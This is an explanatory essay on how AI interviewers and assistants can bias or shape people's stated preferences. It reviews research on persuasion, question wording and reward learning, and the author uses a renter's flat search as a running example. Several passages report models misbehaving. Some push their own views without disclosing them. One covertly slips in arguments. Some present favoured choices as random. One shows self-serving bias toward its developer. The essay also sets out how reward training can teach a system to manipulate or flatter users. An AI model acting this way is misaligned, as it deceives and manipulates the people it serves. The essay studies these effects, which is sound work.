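| The model echoes Ana | "What do you love about the centre?" | "Restaurants on your doorstep, for instance?" | "So the centre is where you really want to be." |
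| The designer works for an agency with a new block to fill | "How important is a gym in the building?" | "Some renters find it saves them a membership." | "So you'd pay more for the right building." |

None of these questions would look odd in a transcript, so a single interview can't show why the questions favoured one answer, but comparing interviews can. If the model is echoing Ana, its questions will favour the suburbs when she says she would rather live there. If the model has a leaning of its own, that leaning should change when the designer swaps the model and keeps the instructions. The agency's influence should disappear when somebody else writes the instructions.

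### Advice that follows the model or the user

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured leanings and echo separately. They asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model pick a side six times per question and treated its usual pick as its own position, though this pattern in its answers needn't be a belief. In fresh conversations, a user then raised the same question, leaned towards one side or the other, and asked for help thinking it through. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side.

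pull towards the model's view = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) / 2

pull towards the user's view = (score when the user agrees − score when the user disagrees) / 2

On one question, Claude Sonnet 5's own view was that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. In one pair of replies, it scored 1.5 with a user who agreed and 2.0 with a user who disagreed. The pull towards its own view was therefore 1.75 and the pull towards the user's was −0.25, so both users got much the same advice. A model that only echoed the user would score 4 and −4, giving a pull of 0 towards its own view and 4 towards the user's.

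On public policy, the models behaved very differently from one another.

| Model | Pull towards its own view | Pull towards the user's view | Replies with no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

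Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever view the user already held. Grok's replies reflected its own view at least as much as the user's. When users asked whether governments should cancel student debt, all six of Grok's replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse have similar results in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

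When a user asked, all six models could argue for either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. So a designer can't show that an interviewer is neutral by having the model write a good case for each side.

The pull towards the model's own view was strongest on moral questions and weakest on policy. Pradhan and colleagues write that every model pushed its views more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy. That can't be true of Grok on the figures above, since four times 1.52 exceeds the maximum of 4, but they found the same ordering across models. They didn't test why. They note that companies publish evaluations of political bias and that they could find none for contested moral advice, so developers may have trained models to hold back their views on politics but not on ethics. The dilemmas may also explain part of the difference. In one,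 an executive could secretly look at a competitor's confidential plans, and most people would probably want a model to argue against that.

When users leaned against the model's view, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when they leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it held a view. Sonnet disclosed this most often, in 42% of its critical replies, while Grok did so in 1%.

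A model that echoes its users' views may still have a leaning of its own. Ministral followed users' views on policy most closely, yet a simple classifier using its internal activity could identify the model's own side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Different instructions might lead the model to express that leaning in its answers.

These results describe models' advice, as judged by other models, and don't show that anybody changed their mind. The users always said which way they leaned and asked for help, in a single English wording, whereas an interviewer is supposed only to ask questions. To adapt the method, the designer of Ana's assistant could script two renters who differ only in whether they lean towards the centre or the suburbs, run many interviews with each, and score the follow-up questions instead of the advice.

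A model's leaning does not necessarily change the views of people who talk to it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Instructing the model to argue for one side moved voters over 10 percentage points more than an ordinary conversation did. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no persuasion, and their margin of error excluded any effect as large as the minimum they had said in advance would matter. For political opinions at least, this suggests that instructions to persuade are a greater risk than the model's own leaning. Ordinary conversation may still have some effect, since Rahman and colleagues' "thinking partners" shifted people's answers about their values for a few minutes without any instruction to persuade.

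### Wording questions to suit the software

A designer can also have a respectable reason for shaping answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, software infers from their choices how much they value each behaviour, and an AI system learns to do what the software rates highly. The software has to assume a rule that connects values to choices, as OPEN does with its logistic formula. If people choose by a different rule, the software infers the wrong values. Researchers usually look for a better rule, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumed one.

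Participants watched pairs of short clips from a delivery game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose that in one clip it collects two coins in three moves while driving away from the goal, and in the other it drives three squares straight towards the goal. The first clip earns −1 and the second −3, so a person who counts points within the clip prefers the first. But the second vehicle is now six squares closer to the goal and will finish four points ahead, so a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second. The first rule is called partial return and the second is called regret.

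The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that was pushed towards one of the rules. They then checked whether the push made people's choices fit the intended rule better, and whether software that assumed this rule more often learned to play well.

| What they varied | People per group | Choices closer to the intended rule? | Better learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
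| Information: each clip came with its points or its regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
| Training: people learned to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret, but not for points |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | For points, but not for regret | Yes, for both |
| Question: "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" in place of "Which path do you prefer?" | 9 | Slightly for points, not reliably for regret | Yes, for both |
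| Question, in a game with random tunnels | 10 | Not reliably | For one rule, mixed for regret |

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The only reliable shift was towards judging the decisions, which the question wasn't meant to encourage.

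The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual judgments even though each person made dozens of them. A few unusual participants could therefore account for some of the weaker effects. The effects of information and training are more convincing because they were larger.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Everyone in a given game had learned the same points for moves, coins and goals, so if two groups chose differently, they must have turned the same preferences into choices in different ways. Getting people to choose in a way closer to the one the software is designed for helps it recover those preferences. The researchers add that a rule people can learn to follow may be useful even if someone discovers exactly how people naturally choose, because software may learn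 more easily from choices that follow the rule.

This works in the game because the researchers told people what to want. Ana has no table of points for flats. She may think about the view if her assistant asks "Which flat would you enjoy more on the day you move in?" and about the rent if it asks "Which flat is the more sensible decision?" If she forms her preference while answering, each question could lead her to a different one. The designer would then have changed what Ana wants, or at least what she thinks she wants, and would have no true scores to check against. Improving how the software learns can't settle this, because software that predicts answers to a slanted question may only have learned the slant. The unintended result with the tunnels also shows that designers can't rely on a wording to influence people only in the ways they intend.

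The method seems reasonable when the person already accepts the goal and needs help judging progress towards it, as when a trainee driver chooses the safer of two manoeuvres. It is much harder to defend when the designer is trying to find out what the person's goal is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats such feedback as a survey measurement rather than an observation of stable preferences. A designer who took that view would at least publish the wording and compare it with a plain question.

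### How far a chatbot can move people

Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant shifted their opinions towards the view it favoured. More recent experiments have tested whether biased models also change people's opinions in conversation.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For half of the acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The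 further change over the two weeks was small enough to be chance, but the original shift had clearly lasted. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no less likeable than the control one.

The control conversations, which barely changed ratings, were about topics such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. They can't show that neutral questions about the manager would also leave moral judgments unchanged. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when someone answers twice. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Only 47 people completed the follow-up, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

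A far larger experiment had a much less alarming result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income whenever they fit the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

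The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' fuller scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

Covert argument had little effect partly because people rarely saw it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because users whose earlier chats gave the chatbot the most openings to raise the subject saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

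Neither figure applies directly to an interviewer. The interviewer raises the topic and stays on it, so Ana can't miss it, and the 1-point figure isn't very reassuring. But an interviewer that only leans toward an answer doesn't argue with her, so 21 points is probably far too high.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer. Before the main test, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a positive or a balanced account of social media. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 of a standard deviation more than the balanced one, and the difference was 0.101 three weeks later. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a designer would need about 560 people in each group to detect the initial effect reliably.

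Persuasion experiments can show that a conversation changes people's answers, roughly by how much, and for how long. They can't show how much answers change when a model only asks questions. The researchers also know which direction of change to look for, because they chose it, whereas the designer of an AI interviewer may not know which way it leans or on which subjects.

### Safeguards against a leaning interviewer

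One precaution is to run the same interview on several models and assign people to them at random, because the choice of model can matter a good deal. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. In another test, by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 of a standard deviation with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. These models were used to persuade, so the differences between models used as interviewers may be smaller.

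If the groups' answers differ, the designer knows that the model is affecting them, but agreement may only mean that the models share a leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 41 models questions from a large American election survey, and all of them came out on the Democratic side of the scale, so averaging over those models would not cancel the lean.

A model may favour some examples over others even when told not to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities on a user's behalf. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly in other conversations, and usually presented the choice as random. It is simpler for Ana's interviewer to give no examples, but if it has to, ordinary software should draw them from a list that covers both sides, in random order. The social-media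 experiment shows that a one-sided account moves people more than a balanced one, but every participant got one or the other, so it can't show whether the balanced account also changed their answers.

Transcript audits can catch leading questions, and a language model can do much of the reading. In *SparkMe* (2026), 35 workers talked about their use of AI with the paper's AI interviewer, and another 35 with a rival system, MimiTalk. A language model then rated every question on a three-point scale for whether it introduced new content, assumed something or judged the answer. Both systems averaged over 2.95 out of 3, and only five questions got the lowest mark. One of the five was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?"

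Five experts in qualitative or user research also read 20 of the transcripts. They rated SparkMe's probing well above MimiTalk's (3.85 out of 5, against 2.70), but rated it somewhat lower for leaving the answer to the participant (3.75 against 4.20). The second difference could be due to chance, but some experts said that SparkMe's longer questions sometimes framed the answer, which would be an understandable side effect of following up more closely.

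A low count of leading questions is reliable only if the audit catches most of them. To test an audit before relying on it, a designer could plant 50 leading questions in real transcripts and count how many it catches. The audit should also cover paraphrases, since Barari and colleagues found that people confirm most of them, whether or not they are accurate. It should count topics across interviews too, because an interviewer that asks every renter about gyms and none about noise could slant the record even if no single question is leading.

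People's impressions of whether a chatbot is biased can't replace an audit or an experiment. Wuttke and colleagues report that respondents in the German migration study rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality. But in Velez and colleagues' study, users rated a chatbot that was covertly arguing with them only 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group rated theirs.

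It also helps if the questioner has no stake in the answer. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models did not show this kind of bias on that question. In another task, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names, and the labels affected the grades. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex, so telling an interviewer to be impartial may not always work.

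Anthropic had a possible stake in the results of its 80,508 interviews about AI, and its own model, Claude, asked the questions and sorted the answers. That doesn't mean the results are slanted, but Anthropic could check by having another company's model interview a few thousand randomly chosen people with the same guide, then code a sample of transcripts from both sets of interviews. The letting agency could run a similar check by having a tenants' group write a second version of its topic guide and using each version with half of its renters.

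## Deciding which answer to keep when methods disagree

Ana's answers disagree even when the interviewer is neutral. She ticked rent on the form, told the interviewer that she needs quiet and would pay more for it, and mostly picked flats near her office when she compared listings. Her assistant now has to decide which of three available flats to list first.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Noise | Answer that favours it |
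| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cheap flat | £950 | 40 minutes | Some traffic | Rent, from the form |
| The quiet flat | £1,030 | 40 minutes | Almost none | Quiet, from the interview |
| The near flat | £1,030 | 10 minutes | Main road | Commute, from the listings |

Ana would like a home that is cheap, quiet and close to work, so all three answers can be true. The answers disagree only about what she would give up, which is what the assistant needs to know. Austin and colleagues write that AI interviewing leaves researchers with "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude".

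### The case for each answer

Ana chose rent before the assistant could influence her, which is a good reason to keep that answer, especially if the company behind the assistant would profit from changing her mind. The answer is also easy to compare with other people's. But Ana spent only a few seconds on the question, and rent was the first option. She may have ticked it because housing is an obvious expense and she had to choose something, in which case her answer is weak evidence of her preferences even though the assistant didn't influence it.

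People who prefer the interview answer value the thinking that went into it. Working through one's reasons can shape an opinion, which Austin and colleagues call "deliberation within", a phrase they trace to the political theorist Robert Goodin. Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed the values cards, find values appealing because they are supposed to be what people really care about, whereas preferences depend on how people currently understand their options. Their participants said they finished with a better idea of what was important to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar standard, which is what a person would want if they knew more and thought harder. When Ana filled in the form, she had forgotten her winter of bad sleep, which was real and relevant.

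An interviewer can also steer a person's reflection. The interviewer asked about noise because Ana happened to mention a bar, and if she had mentioned her overdraft, she might have finished the interview determined to save money. Austin and colleagues point out that thinking a question through could moderate people's views by raising reasons on the other side, or could give them more room to defend what they already believe. Feeling clearer about what she wants doesn't settle which answer to keep, just as it didn't for Geiecke and Jaravel's participants. Her answer would be more convincing if the interviewer had also asked what she would give up for quiet and what she misses about living above a bar, and if a second interview that began with rent had led to the same answer.

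Economists often trust choices over words, because a choice means giving something up. Suppose Ana's last two leases, like her picks among the listings, were for flats near her office. These leases are weaker evidence of her preferences than they seem. She took the first flat because she had a week to find somewhere, and the second because it was round the corner and she knew the area. No quiet flat she could afford was available either time, so we can't tell from the leases whether she would have taken one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and that a choice by itself fits many explanations. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or may want exactly that sequence of fruit. To learn anything from Ana's leases, an observer has to assume something about what she knew and what else she could have had.

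If Slovic is right that people often construct their preferences when asked, Ana may never have had a fixed view on whether a quiet street is worth £80 a month. In that case, none of the three answers would be a more accurate report than the others, and it would be more useful to ask whether she reached her answer in a fair way. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account of decisions, in which a person judges the options by several separate standards, weighs those judgments against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Ana may be sure that the near flat is loud and the quiet flat is far away, but have no settled way of trading noise against travel time.

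Sometimes weighing the options produces no result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. The assistant can test for this with a small hypothetical discount. If Ana finds the quiet flat and the near flat exactly equal, £10 off one of them should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has no exchange rate between quiet and nearness for the assistant to discover.

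Judging the procedure is difficult because somebody has to decide what makes it fair, and a letting agency and a tenants' group would probably disagree. Ana also doesn't construct all her preferences on the spot. She surely didn't want to live above a bar again even before the interview. But this approach seems the most realistic for her trade-offs, and it gives the assistant a practical next step. Her listings gave no noise figure, so showing her the pairs again with one would be fairer and would take two minutes.

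### Preferences, guesses and mistakes

An answer may also not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers have worked hard on combining people's ratings but seldom checked whether the ratings express preferences. They divide answers into four types.

| Type | What happened | How it might look with Ana | What they suggest |
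| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The person had no view and answered because someone asked | She picks a gas hob one week and an electric one the next | Leave it out or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The person built an answer from whatever came to mind | She would pay £80 for quiet after talking about the bar, and £20 after talking about her savings | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
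| Measurement artefact | The question or the rating process failed | She takes a monthly rent for a weekly one | Fix the question or screen out careless answers |
| Genuine preference | The person expressed a real attitude, perhaps one still forming | She turns down every flat above a bar, however the assistant describes it | Use it |

A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and under different wordings, fit with the person's related views, and predict what they do. Constructed preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. They worry more about answers that vary with the wording or order of the options, and about answers with no preference behind them.

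The evidence comes from two collections of ratings. In the first, PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

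These proportions don't show how common each type is, since the researchers chose all 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also classified the cases largely by the subject of each exchange. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they counted inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. But someone could rate a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next and mean "nothing wrong with it" both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical to an observer.

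The second collection, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues took seven pairs of similar requests and report that people's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. However, in four of the pairs they considered one request worse than the other, so people should have scored them differently. In their closer analysis, more than 100 of the 240 gaps went in the expected direction, and only 11.6% of all cases were strongly inconsistent. In the most striking of these, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

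They also ran a small survey of their own on wording, but it adds very little to the case. Of the 15 people surveyed, two (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more when only the wording changed. The average ratings supposedly moved by 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people changing their scores that much.

Dropping the least consistent people from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The remaining answers aren't necessarily better. Consistent people tended to rate requests as more harmful, and someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a trained model. Keeping only steady answers can also discard useful information. If Ana's assistant did this, it would keep her answer about the bar but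 lose the fact that she is torn about money.

Steady answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ana could use "quiet" to mean no traffic, thick walls or no nightlife. We can find out which by asking her what she means, but not by repeating the original question.

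### When the assistant can change what it is scored on

Suppose Ana keeps using the assistant for months, and its developer trains it to get high ratings from her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could teach a system to change people's preferences. Developers usually treat a person's way of scoring as fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter.

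In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but the theory makes him a believer and he gives each later one 100 points. After three, the system has 100 more points than if it had left him alone. Bob is satisfied by then, though he would have been appalled at the start.

The same could happen less dramatically with flats. Few flats are quiet, so Ana rates each week's list 4 out of 10. If the assistant instead spends a week persuading her that noise doesn't matter, she rates that week's list 0, but then rates the plentiful noisy flats 6.

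| Total rating after | Looking for quiet flats | Persuading her first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 4 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 12 | 12 |
| 4 weeks | 16 | 18 |

Training that rewards the total over four weeks or more therefore favours persuasion, even if nobody at the company wants it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for simple cases with two states of mind. If the system can get more reward per step after changing the person than it ever could before, changing them increases its total reward over a long enough period. Shortening the period doesn't reliably prevent this, because some kinds of influence raise reward immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later.

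These examples also show how keeping one answer and discarding the rest can fail. An assistant that always served Ana's first answer would still be sending her cheap flats after a large pay rise. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it can be harmful as well as inconvenient. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him believing in them. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that always served his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

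Relying on the last answer is even riskier, because the assistant could then use any method that left Ana satisfied at the end. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is similar, since people judge a reply after reading it, and suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

A compromise is to serve the preferences Ana would have had without the assistant. A control group like the one that talked about films can estimate these for renters on average, but not for Ana, and the assistant would have to ignore anything she had learned from talking to it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and each one either leaves room for unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if the person would approve in every state of mind they might end up in, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option. These are mathematical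 arguments about invented people, so they show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not how often real systems follow it.

### Judging the assistant instead of the answer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy a person's preferences. They would instead hold it to the standard of a good assistant, which is open about its uncertainty, recognises that some choices are hard, and helps people decide without pretending to know which option is best. Such an assistant also respects the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and considers other people. They argue that much RLHF already works roughly like this, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

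Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant still has to learn what Ana likes, and they leave it to society to settle what good assistance involves. So their proposal doesn't choose between the three flats. Its main advantage is that an outsider can apply it without knowing what Ana really wants. A reviewer can check whether the assistant told her that her answers conflict, showed her flats that fit each answer, and avoided pushing one flat, but nobody can check in the same way whether quiet is her true preference.

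### Combining answers and keeping the conflict

If the aim is only to predict what Ana will choose, the assistant may not need to keep just one answer. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993), Huber and colleagues used a large national study to compare three sources of information: people's direct statements about what they wanted, their comparisons of pairs, and their ratings of complete descriptions. Models that combined sources consistently predicted choices better than models that relied on one, and the most accurate used all three. The researchers suggest that each task captures a different part of how people choose.

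Ratings of complete descriptions also predicted better when people had done other tasks first, but those tasks may have helped form the preferences that the test then measured.

Combining answers that really conflict can produce a preference the person never expressed. The average of Ana's three answers, for example, describes a flat with middling rent, a middling commute and a fair amount of traffic. The assistant can rank listings by a combined score, but it should also store each answer with its date and the question that produced it.

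The assistant can find out what kind of conflict it has by asking about the same trade-off in two formats and repeating both after two weeks, with no interview in between. For example, it can ask Ana how much extra she would pay each month for a quiet street, and also estimate that amount from her choices between pairs of listings that state the noise level.

| What happens | Likely explanation | What the assistant should do |
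| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formats give the same figure both times | A settled preference, unless she remembered her answers | Act on it, and check it against a real flat |
| The formats differ, but each gives the same figure again | Each format brings different considerations to mind, as in preference reversals | Keep both figures and show Ana the conflict |
| Both figures move the same way | Her circumstances or her views have changed | Ask what changed, and use the new figures |
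| The figure was high after the interview and has fallen since | Probably a temporary effect of the interview | Rely mainly on the later figure |
| The figures jump about | No settled preference, or careless answers | Show varied flats and avoid firm conclusions |

Suppose Ana says £80 and then £75, while her choices imply £25 both times. The assistant can treat £25 to £80 as a range, but it shouldn't record a single figure in between, such as £50. It can then apply a practical version of Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule. If a quiet flat costs up to £25 more than a similar noisy one, both methods favour it, so the assistant can put it first. If it costs over £80 more, neither method favours it. If the difference is in between, the assistant should show her both flats and explain why it can't rank them. The quiet flat on her list costs exactly £80 more than the cheap one, so she should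 see both.

The assistant should also be more cautious when Ana can't easily undo what it does. An unnecessary viewing takes an hour of her time, so the assistant can arrange one on weak evidence. It should have much better evidence before it hides every flat on a main road, because she would never find out what she had missed. Before she signs a year's lease, it could suggest that she stand outside the near flat at eleven on a Friday night, since she will probably learn more from that than from another round of questions.
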